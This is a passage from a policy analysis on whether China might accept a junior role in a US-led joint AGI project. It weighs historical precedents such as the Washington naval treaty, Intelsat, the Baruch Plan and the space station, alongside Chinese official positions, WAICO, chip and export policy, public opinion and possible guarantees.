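The ratio became a grievance in Japan. Katō Kanji, an admiral on the delegation, saw it as both a mark of inferiority and a military danger, and officers who agreed with him gradually took over the navy's leadership. Other events seemed to confirm their view. Britain let its alliance with Japan lapse as part of the Washington settlement, and in 1924 the US Congress barred nearly all Japanese immigration.

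In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, extended the limits to smaller warships. It allowed Japan almost 70% of American tonnage in those classes overall, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. It also barred the powers from starting to build replacement capital ships until the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japan's civilian government signed despite the objections of the naval staff, who accused it of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the next year.

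In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded naval equality with the United States and Britain, and it walked out of the next naval conference when they refused. Its conquests in China after 1931 had also made it less interested in limits of any kind, so its lower ratio was not the only reason it left.

Leaving the treaty made Japan's position worse. In 1940 Congress approved a naval building programme that, by Japanese estimates, would reduce Japan's fleet to about 30% of the American one by 1944. Katō Tomosaburō had been right that 60% was more than Japan could get in an arms race. The treaty failed anyway because Japan's later leaders judged it by the rank it gave Japan rather than by what would probably happen without it. If China accepted a minority share, its leaders would have to defend that share at home for as long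 as the project lasted.

### Western Europe in Intelsat

Intelsat, a consortium, built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founding text gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966).

| Members in 1964 | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
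| Western Europe | 30.5% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% |

Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, probably a mistake for 61%. Later members could take at most 17% of the votes. That would have reduced a 61% share to 50.6%, but a 60.1% share to 49.9%, which is below the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought gives.

The United States could therefore always win an ordinary vote alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, such as the type of satellite and the budget, needed 12.5 points on top of the American vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so Washington needed some European help. But Western Europe could block a decision only if its large countries stayed together. If West Germany alone sided with Washington, its 6.1 points would bring the total from America's partners to 14.6. After 60 days without agreement, some decisions needed only 8.5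 extra points, which the three non-European allies could supply without any European help.

Europe accepted because it had no good alternative. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) estimated that European countries would need several years at best to launch a communications satellite on their own rockets, and many years to compete. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They could, however, bargain as a group, and US State Department records from March 1964 show them rejecting an American proposal for separate talks with each country.

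Intelsat membership was also cheap and easy to leave. Western Europe's share of the planned $200 million cost was $61 million. No member had to pay towards an overrun, and any member could withdraw on three months' notice. Members could use inventions from Intelsat contracts royalty-free, but only for Intelsat's own system.

Europe also gained a promise to renegotiate. The agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent terms by early 1969. The American position paper had noted that US bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years, and predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting an American company, Comsat, manage the temporary one.

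This promise had a weakness, because the old rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them. The new agreement was due in 1970 but took effect only in February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The United States did keep its promise, though. Forethought reports that the new terms capped the American vote at 40%, ended Comsat's management by 1979 and made it easier to set up regional systems.

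Washington had practical reasons to give way. It needed other countries to host ground stations and to support it in the body that allocated radio frequencies, where each country had one vote. Everyone also expected the American lead to shrink. A project that automated AI research might instead increase the leader's advantage, which would make a promise to renegotiate worth much less.

Europe had formal voting rights in Intelsat but did not get an equal share of the work. At one point the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, and American companies received 92% of its spending. From 1965 Washington also refused to help other countries build or launch communications satellites unless they complied with Intelsat's rules. In the early 1970s, in a letter reproduced by The Black Vault, it offered to launch European satellites that were peaceful and consistent with international agreements,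 which left it with a say over which satellites qualified. Europe decided in 1973 to build its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. It could catch up while still a junior member because membership did not require it to stop developing rockets.

Intelsat's members could also keep military work out of the project. In 1964 the Pentagon wanted up to half of the satellites' capacity for the American government. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part in such a system, and the Pentagon dropped the plan and built its own satellites. This separation would be much harder in a joint AI project, because companies and armies can use the same model.

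### The Soviet Union and Intersputnik

The United States also invited the Soviet Union to join Intelsat, but was in no hurry for an answer. In March 1964 the State Department's legal adviser recommended holding talks in June, when negotiations with Europe would be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal".

The two sides met in Geneva that month. According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, the Soviet delegates questioned why telephone traffic should give the United States a majority and objected that existing members could set harsh terms for latecomers. The Americans replied that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

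The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972) estimates that the Soviet Union would have had 0.5% of the votes. The Soviet Union also objected to the plan for a single global system, which it saw as hostile to its own Molniya satellites, and to a membership rule that excluded East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and China. The American share was so large partly because the formula counted domestic telephone calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, including calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico. An AI project would face a similar argument about what to count, because votes based on investment would favour the United States and votes based on population would favour China.

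The Soviet Union objected more to unequal votes than to unequal financial stakes. In 1969 its observer at the Intelsat conference proposed giving every country equal rights on the governing body and sharing costs and profits according to use. The proposal appears in *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969).

In November 1971 the Soviet Union and eight other communist countries signed an agreement to create Intersputnik. JAXA's text of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the Intersputnik* gives each member one vote. The CIA still expected Moscow to make the important decisions, because no other member could build or launch the satellites. Six months later, Intelsat had 83 members and seven working satellites, while Intersputnik had nine members and a prototype in testing.

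Refusing to join Intelsat did the Soviet Union little harm at home, since by 1969 it already had 28 ground stations serving more than 20 million people in remote regions. It also agreed to run part of the emergency "hot line" to Washington over Intelsat satellites, which let it use the system without joining. China can similarly serve its own market with its own models. But Intersputnik's slow start suggests that a Chinese-led AI project would need to offer better technology as well as more equal votes.

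### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch offered to give them up, but only after international controls were in place. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining to the production of bomb material, and would inspect all countries. If a state tried to build a bomb, the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not veto its punishment.

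The order of these steps worried the Soviet Union. It would have to admit inspectors while the United States still had the bomb, though secrecy was one of its few protections against American bombers. It would then have to trust Washington to disarm, under an authority that would probably have a pro-American majority. Without a veto, it could not stop that majority from punishing it.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. He wanted a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones within three months, while his government kept its veto. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. That December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then failed in the Security Council.

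Better terms might have brought the two sides closer. Baruch had added the rule against vetoes to a milder American draft overseen by Dean Acheson, who thought the addition would doom the plan. The rule also gained Washington little, because punishing a great power would probably mean war whether or not that power had a veto. The Soviets also moved somewhat, accepting in late 1946 that no veto should apply to the inspectors' daily work and offering in 1948 to let the ban and the controls start together.

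But Moscow never accepted international ownership of its nuclear industry, and Stalin had made the bomb a top priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The first Soviet reactor started up five days before the UN commission voted. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argued that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans did. President Truman was also inflexible. He told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

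Probably no terms would have satisfied both the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946. Moscow would not stop its weapons program before it had a bomb, and Washington would not disarm until it trusted the inspections. A deal that allowed the Soviets a small arsenal might have overcome Moscow's objection, but it would have defeated the purpose of the plan.

The refusal also worked out for Moscow. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and never used them to stop the Soviet programme, which ended the American monopoly with its first test in August 1949. China could likewise refuse a junior role in AI and try to catch up on its own, but this would fail if the leader's advantage became decisive first.

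### Britain's consent right over the bomb

Britain's wartime nuclear partnership is the closest precedent for joining a laboratory in the United States. Britain was ahead in bomb research in 1941, and its officials responded coolly when President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October. The Americans overtook it within a year. In July 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should merge the programmes while it still had something to contribute. By early 1943 American officials were withholding most of their information from the British.

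Churchill recovered some access through the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Britain then sent many of its leading nuclear scientists to North America, including about twenty to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

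Britain had a veto on paper over the use of the atomic bomb, but its consent to the bombing of Japan, given in July 1945, was largely a formality. Britain depended on the United States for its security and finances, and could hardly have refused.

The right did not last long after the war. Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1944 that full cooperation would continue, but he died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy of the promise. In August 1946 Congress, which did not know about the Quebec Agreement, passed the McMahon Act and banned the sharing of nuclear weapons secrets with any country. Senior senators were furious when they learned in 1947 that Britain had a say over the American bomb. Britain gave up its consent right in January 1948 in exchange for limited technical information. Its leverage came mainly from its shared control of uranium from the Belgian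 Congo, which the United States needed.

By then Britain had decided to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the effort, and Britain tested the weapon in October 1952. The United States had dropped its guarantee to Britain when it no longer needed British help. It restored close nuclear cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb and shown that it could manage without American help. Beijing would notice that Britain had friendlier relations with Washington than China has, and that Britain's most lasting gain was what its scientists had learned.

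### Russia and the space station

Russia had more experience running space stations than any other country when it joined the American-led project in 1993. Its Mir station had been in orbit since 1986. But the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia could not afford the planned replacement, Mir-2. The American project was also in trouble, and in June 1993 it survived a vote in the House of Representatives by 216 to 215.

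The United States led the management of the combined station, while Russia kept ownership and control of its own modules. NASA paid Russia $400 million for visits to Mir and related work, and the United States also paid for the first module, which a Russian company built. Washington wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for hostile states, and Moscow agreed to limit a sale of rocket technology to India.

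Russia gave up some independence when it brought Mir down in 2001, after NASA had pressed it to spend its scarce money on the International Space Station. But it kept its rockets, its crew capsules and the staff to operate them. Its lack of money also hurt its partners by delaying the main Russian living module by about two years.

Each side soon depended on the other. Russian engines raised the station's orbit, while American equipment supplied much of its electricity. After the United States retired the space shuttle in 2011, only Russian capsules could carry crews to the station until 2020, and NASA eventually paid about $90 million a seat. The partnership survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian officials threatened to leave but then agreed to stay until 2028.

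### Which cases most resemble China and AI

| Offer | Relation to the United States | What joining would cost | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval ratio, 1922 | Rival | Ships above 60% of American tonnage | Accepted | Left at the end of 1936 |
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Ally | Most of a separate bomb effort | Accepted | Lost its consent right in 1948 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Rival | The whole bomb programme | Refused | Tested a bomb in 1949 |
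| Intelsat, Western Europe, 1964 | Allies | Money, and hopes of a rival system | Accepted | Got better terms in 1973 |
| Intelsat, Soviet Union, 1964 | Rival | Possibly a separate international system | Refused | Founded a small rival |
| Space station, 1993 | Former rival | Mir, and plans for Mir-2 | Accepted | Still a partner |

Allies accepted a lesser share more readily, but being an ally did not guarantee that the terms would last. Britain lost its rights within five years, while Russia kept its place even while the United States was arming its opponent in a war. The leader's continued need for the junior partner once the project was running is a better predictor than alliance of whether the terms lasted. The United States needed Russia's engines and capsules every year, but it needed British scientists only until the bomb worked.

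This is a problem for a joint AI project because China's main contribution would be to stop competing, and its leverage would fade once it had stopped. China would keep more leverage if it also supplied something the project continued to use. Until the United States found other suppliers, China's dominance in refining rare earths, which chipmaking equipment and many other machines need, might give it the kind of leverage that Congo uranium gave Britain.

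The two rivals that accepted, Japan and Russia, were running out of money, and both kept working forces of their own. China can afford to keep competing but is short of chips. A severe enough shortage might lead it to accept too, but Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the frontier.

A draft like MAGIC most resembles the Baruch Plan, since it would require a rival to end its own programme while the leader was still ahead. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union had nothing to sell and no finished bomb to give up, whereas China would be closing successful companies. China also has more to gain from an agreement than the Soviet Union did if its leaders believe that AI could escape human control. An American atomic bomb threatened the Soviet Union only if Americans decided to use it, but an American AI system that escaped control could harm China without anyone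 in Washington intending it.

The Washington treaty is the most hopeful precedent for a bargain between rivals, but it capped separate fleets rather than creating a joint project. Inspectors could count battleships, which took years to build, so Japan would have had plenty of warning if the United States had cheated. A training run may take only months, and a better algorithm could make a model more capable without any visible construction. To give China the security that Japan got from the fortifications ban, an AI agreement would have to limit both the size of the United States' lead and what it could do with that lead.

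## What Chinese leaders, experts and the public say about rank and dependence

Chinese officials want equal treatment in AI and independence from foreign suppliers. A joint project could offer equal treatment through votes or titles, but independence requires chips, staff and models that China controls. Beijing's conduct suggests it cares more about independence. It founded an AI organisation in which it has one vote among dozens, yet it has turned away American chips that its companies wanted.

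### Equality and self-reliance in official texts

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", to have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and supports talks within the United Nations on an institution to govern AI. A project that the United States founded with eight allies, and that capped training everywhere else, would conflict with all three positions.

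China's action plan of July 2025 lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. Premier Li Qiang warned on the day it was released that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions a government white paper called *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, whose title implies that the present system is neither just nor equitable. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a comparison by one Chinese institute, which describes the American approach as export controls, small exclusive groups and technology blocs. Beijing could reject a US-led project in the same terms.

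But much of this language is decades old. "Equality and mutual benefit" was one of the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence that China and India agreed in 1954. China kept using the phrase when it took a 9% share of ITER and when it accepted harsher trade rules than other WTO members. It also holds a UN Security Council veto, which most countries lack. China has talked about equality both before accepting unequal terms and before refusing them, so the phrase is a poor guide to what it would do next.

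Chinese leaders have also long called for self-reliance, and officials have backed those calls with money and orders. Xi told Chinese scientists in 2018 that a country cannot get core technologies by buying or begging for them. In 2024 the state put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a third chip investment fund. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China needed an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. That October, the Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips and several other fields.

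All of this raises what China can expect to gain by staying out of a joint project and gives ministries, chipmakers and local governments a financial interest in refusing, though it does not forbid China to join. A leader who accepted limits on Chinese training would also have to explain why the country had spent so much on being able to train without such limits.

The texts are less clear about how high China wants to rank. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) quotes Xi urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. Werbach contrasts this with the Trump administration's idea of a race that one side wins, and says AGI is less central to the thinking of leading AI developers in China. If Chinese leaders share that view, the main argument for joining is weaker, because they would not expect to lose everything by coming second.

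That view may be changing. In a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua University, Lu Chuanying wrote that AGI could reshape "even international power configuration" and called it an issue of paramount strategic importance. One scholar's essay does not show what Xi believes, but if the government came to agree with Lu, it would have more reason both to fear exclusion and to distrust an American host.

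### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in his July 2025 speech. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It will have its headquarters there, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

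More countries joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Vietnam. The United States, India, Japan and the members of the European Union are not on the list. A Chinese centre estimates that the 37 have nearly half of the world's population, though recent national figures add up to about 40%. China alone has more than two fifths of the members' combined population.

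The organisation is not yet operating, and its founding agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

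WAICO's voting rules give China no special power. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the Council, WAICO's decision-making body, must first try to reach consensus and, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A meeting needs two thirds of the membership, so with 38 members it could go ahead with 26. Eighteen votes would then be enough to pass a decision, even if China objected or stayed away. China would hold one of the 38 formal votes, or 2.6%, compared with 26% at the AIIB.

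China therefore does not insist on a large vote in every institution it values. It can accept a small vote in WAICO because it will host the headquarters and many of the other members need its technology. WAICO also has little power to use against China. The agreement confines the organisation to civilian AI and gives it tasks such as training officials, matching suppliers with buyers, aligning standards and encouraging open-source work. Magliveras describes no limit on what members may train at home, and a member can leave on a year's notice.

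A commentary published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) described an earlier, more ambitious version of WAICO, with a technology-sharing platform, an "equity adjustment mechanism" and a rapid response unit. The agreement creates only the Council and a secretariat, though the Council can add other bodies. The commentary also called WAICO "complementary, not contradictory" to existing efforts, which would leave China free to join other projects as well.

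China's leadership of WAICO could still make a junior role elsewhere more embarrassing. Xi presented the organisation as a way to "answer the call of the Global South", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." A few years later, China would have trouble explaining to the same audience why it had joined a project whose treaty nine rich countries could amend on their own.

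### Chips refused and technology withheld

The limits on buying Nvidia chips are better evidence than speeches because China imposed them when its developers were short of computing power. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed.

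Beijing had motives besides independence. The limits gave Huawei customers, and officials said they worried that American chips might contain hidden ways to track or disable them. Refusing a weak chip can also help a buyer bargain for a better one. In December President Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200. According to Reuters, Chinese customs officers were first told that the chip could not enter the country, but by the end of January Beijing had approved the purchase of several hundred thousand.

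Three hundred thousand H200s would add about a tenth to China's stock of computing power. Beijing seems to have valued reducing its dependence more than a mediocre chip but less than a large number of good ones. This overstates what it was willing to give up, because Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. Now that Washington is restricting rentals, Beijing would give up much more by refusing chips again, so its decision would be better evidence of how much it values independence.

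On 16 October 2026 China proposed banning the export of 14 technologies and requiring export licences for 26 more, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Of these 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the armed forces, core government work or critical information networks.

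The draft controls would restrict overseas deployment of models that contain listed technology but not API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They also exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases. China would therefore keep most of the foreign users it gains from open models and lose little from the controls, which makes them weaker evidence than the chip limits.

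China's proposed export controls would matter in a joint laboratory because Chinese engineers who went to the United States might need Beijing's permission to use their employers' best methods there. Beijing could grant permission or change the list of controlled technologies, so the controls would not stop China from joining if its leaders wanted to. They would let the government decide what China contributed and when. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times said that the country had moved from relying on imported technology to both importing and exporting it. A country that sees itself this way will expect something in return for its knowledge as well as its money. However, Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

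China has used the same list in a negotiation before. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. It later said it would firmly oppose a forced sale. Yet, as Werbach notes, Beijing eventually accepted a deal that moved the app to American control. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, kept just under 20% of the new company and ownership of the algorithm.

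ByteDance recently took a minority stake in an American-controlled venture after Chinese officials had ruled out a sale, which shows that a public refusal can be an opening position. However, the deal mattered far less than a joint AI project would, and ByteDance faced a ban in the United States if it refused. It also kept its business in the rest of the world, much as China kept its own programmes when it joined Dubna and ITER.

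### Equal standing in the talks with Washington

Official AI talks between China and the United States have treated the two countries as equals since the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. Each side sends its own delegation and publishes its own account, and the talks involve no votes. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, a promise that applied equally to both countries.

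This equality requires very little of Washington, and American officials still claim a higher rank. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the two countries the "AI superpowers" but said that the United States was "the undisputed leader", Semafor reported. The two countries' leaders had agreed that month to launch a new dialogue on AI, and Beijing still went ahead with it in September. Beijing can apparently tolerate an American claim to be first when the claim carries no obligations, but a charter that gave the United States 52% of the votes would write that rank into the project's rules.

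After two years of formal equality in the talks, a 23% vote would look like a demotion, even if it came with more access and influence than the talks provide. It might seem like a promotion if China had never negotiated with the United States on AI.

Beijing sees no conflict between discussing safety and guarding its technology. China's draft export controls came out while the two governments were making progress on the dialogue and on a way to notify each other of AI incidents, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). So far China has cooperated on matters that do not interfere with its own laboratories.

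Some Chinese institutions want the access a project could provide. Semafor cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, then its newest model. The think tank may have wanted to study the model's risks, or to learn how far ahead it was. Either way, the request suggests dialogue does not fully replace seeing the leading developer's work.

### Three ways to seek status

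Research on status helps explain why a state might refuse a deal that would make it richer and safer. In *Status Seekers* (2010), Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko applied a theory from social psychology to China and Russia. In this theory, people want to belong to groups they can be proud of. A low-ranking group can try to join the leading group, compete with it, or excel in another field. Its choice depends on whether the leading group admits newcomers and whether the ranking seems fair and likely to last.

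| Strategy | When a state tends to choose it | What it predicts for a joint project | Chinese conduct that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the leading club | The club admits newcomers who follow its rules | China accepts a junior seat if it can rise to full rank | Joining the WTO |
| Compete | The club is closed, and its lead seems unfair or temporary | China refuses and tries to overtake the project | Spending on domestic chips |
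| Seek standing elsewhere | The club is closed, and its lead seems likely to last | China leaves the frontier to others but leads in another field | WAICO and open-weight models |

By these criteria, Forethought's charter would encourage China to compete. China could buy shares, but it could not become a founding member through investment or good behaviour. A project with the same votes and a clear route to founder status would look more like a club that China could enter, although the theory does not cover how long China would be willing to wait.

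The third strategy is the most relevant to a joint project because it would let China come second in one field without feeling inferior overall. If China led the world in robots, industrial uses of AI or supplying poorer countries, it might mind less about an American majority in a frontier laboratory. But a limit that ended China's open releases would take away one of the main fields in which it now leads.

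Deng Yong argued in *China's Struggle for Status* (2008) that China may be the most status-conscious country in the world, and that it has wanted other states to recognise it as a great power without fearing it. Joining a joint AI project with strict safety rules could reassure other countries, but a visibly junior place in it would weaken China's claim to be a great power. When China has put reassurance first, it has usually been poorer and weaker than it is now.

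The theory explains past choices more easily than it predicts new ones. China is following at least two of the three strategies at once, so almost anything it did would fit one of them. Most of its conduct also has a practical explanation. Domestic chips protect it from sanctions, and WAICO may win customers for Chinese companies. The clearest sign that China valued status for its own sake would be giving up something useful for a better title, and none of its recent AI decisions is an unambiguous example.

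### Chinese experts on working with the United States

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) drew on those talks shortly after the Beijing summit in May. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, called China and the United States "the world's two leading AI powers" and wrote that many experts in both countries now think some risks are too large for any one country to handle, which is also the premise of a joint project.

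Xiao wants more expert dialogue, better communication about incidents, and joint discussions of how to test models, which is far less than a joint project. She also writes that "no major power wants to fall behind", and she blames American policy for treating AI mainly as a contest.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao comes closer to favouring joint development. He suggests joint pilot projects on climate monitoring, disease forecasting and farming, and sharing basic algorithms to help poorer countries. These all concern useful applications, and a country could take part without revealing its best models. He advises against rushing into technical cooperation on military AI.

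Sun adds that working with the United States is not meant to create a "G2", in which the two countries run the world together. If China avoids even an equal partnership that excludes everyone else, partly to keep its standing among developing countries, it would find a minority place among America's allies even harder to defend. Sun also says that no effective system of technology governance can work without both China and the United States. If China believes this, it will not expect to make concessions to join a project.

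Some Chinese scientists would accept much stricter limits than these scholars propose. In October 2025 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and his colleague Zhang Yaqin signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Their signatures show that fear of losing control of AI extends beyond the West, but the ban would bind China and the United States equally, so signing does not show that they would accept an American majority in a shared laboratory.

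Technologists who run companies have spoken more about rank. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that China could not remain a follower in AI forever. He said the real gap was between original work and imitation, and that his company lacked advanced chips rather than money. Someone who thinks this way would be attracted by more chips, but would still see China as a follower if the project did its original work in the United States.

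None of these people proposed a joint frontier laboratory with the United States, on equal or unequal terms. Their silence is weak evidence of opposition, because nobody has made an offer for them to discuss and a Chinese academic would take a professional risk by recommending that China accept a junior role. Scholars who write in English for American readers are likely to be among the more cooperative, so their views may make Beijing look more willing than it is. But Sun and Xiao's centre is very unlikely to publish proposals that the government finds unacceptable, so their modest list is a fair guide to what officials will currently allow.

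### Public opinion

Chinese people have generally been suspicious of American intentions. The Pew Research Center interviewed 3,154 adults in China in April and May 2016 and found that 52% thought the United States was trying to prevent China from becoming as powerful as itself, while 29% thought it accepted that China would eventually be an equal. The survey predates the trade war and the chip controls, which are unlikely to have reduced this suspicion.

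More recent polling suggests that Chinese views of the United States can improve as well as worsen. When Tsinghua's security centre surveyed 2,661 people in November 2022, about 59% had an unfavourable view of the United States. Its later surveys used a five-point scale, and the average rating for the United States rose from 1.85 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025, which is still low.

Chinese people are also unusually optimistic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The approximately 1,000 Chinese respondents answered online and were more urban and better educated than the population. This optimism could make people less willing to give up domestic development for safety, and also more interested in a project that promised to share the profits.

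None of these surveys asked whether China should accept a minority role in a joint AI project, or what it should demand in return. Dislike of the United States does not by itself determine whether China would accept such a role, as its WTO deal with Washington showed.

Some evidence suggests that the government could make an unpopular compromise more acceptable to the public. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents to imagine that their leaders had retreated in a territorial dispute. People disapproved less when the government gave certain justifications, such as mediation by the United Nations or China's identity as a peaceful nation. Similarly, Beijing might find it easier to defend a junior role in a project with UN backing than in one that Washington had announced. The analogy is imperfect, however, because a territorial crisis ends,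 while a junior role would remain visible for years.

People in China also do not always answer polls candidly. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) compared direct questions about support for the government with a method that hid each person's answer among several others. Support was about 25 percentage points higher when people were asked directly. People have less to fear from a question about the United States, but they still know which answer officials prefer, and state media influence their actual views.

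Xi and a handful of colleagues would make the decision, not the public. Outsiders would be unlikely to see their discussions, and they could reverse years of official language in a day if they thought the terms were good enough. But the Party is due to choose its leadership for the following five years at its 2027 congress, and a leader who wants to stay in office would probably not want to accept a junior role shortly before then.

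## Which guarantees could make a minority role acceptable

Under Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" charter, China would gain little by joining that it could not get by staying outside and obeying the rules. Better terms would have to leave China with something useful even if the United States broke its promises. Several guarantees could do that, but Washington would find it hardest to grant the ones that would protect China most.

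### What membership adds to good standing

In Forethought's draft, an outside country is in good standing if it has verifiably not trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and has not attacked a member, including by cyberattack. China would face the same training limit if it joined, so membership would mainly change what it receives.

| | In good standing | Later member |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | Part of a 10% share set aside for all such countries | The same, plus profits on any equity it buys |
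| Models | Cheap, restricted API access | The same |
| Chips | No right to frontier chips | May buy H100s or better |
| Promises | No use of AI to violate its sovereignty, and a fair share of newly valuable resources | The same |
| Influence | No seat on the board | Votes, and a board seat above 1% of the investment |

The profits are less attractive than they look because China would be putting about $230 billion into a venture whose host could freeze the money. If the project made $100 billion a year, China's free share of about 0.9% would bring in $0.9 billion, and a full 23% stake would bring in another $23 billion.

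The right to buy chips is worth more, because chips are China's greatest shortage. However, the draft sets no quantity or price, and Washington has already allowed some H200 sales without asking China to join a project. A right to a stated number of chips each year would be a stronger reason to join.

The training limit is also less secure than it appears, because the project can change it. The draft does not list such a change among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently lower the limit with its own 52% of the votes. China would face this risk whether it joined the project or stayed in good standing without joining.

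Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. As a later member, China would help pay for machines it could not access or switch off. On these terms, it would probably do better to stay in good standing, which requires only compliance, than to join. That might satisfy the drafters, who mainly want rivals to stop racing, but the project would not get China's money or engineers.

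### Promises about sovereignty and limits on the lead

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two assurances a leading state could offer. With a sovereignty guarantee, the leader promises not to use its AI to threaten other states, for example by making their nuclear weapons useless. With a balance-of-power guarantee, the leader accepts limits on its lead or shares what it builds.

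The leading side prefers the sovereignty guarantee because it can keep most of its advantage. The weaker side has good reason to want the other kind, because a promise to respect sovereignty can cover only the dangerous technologies that people foresee. By the time a new one appears, the weaker state may be too far behind to insist on adding it. Forethought's charter offers China a sovereignty guarantee but no way to enforce it.

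### Guarantees about decisions

A veto over specified decisions would address China's fear that the founders will change the terms after it has closed its own frontier programme. The obvious decisions to cover are treaty amendments, deployment and the release of weights. China would also want a veto over changes to the training limit and over transfers of intellectual property, since a two-thirds majority could otherwise transfer the project's inventions to an American company.

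A Chinese veto over deployment would expose the United States to delays, and it might have to make concessions to end a deadlock. The veto could also be bypassed without breaking the rules. If the project used a new model only inside its own laboratory, to automate AI research, the United States could argue that this was not deployment and needed no vote. To prevent this, the charter would have to define deployment to include internal use.

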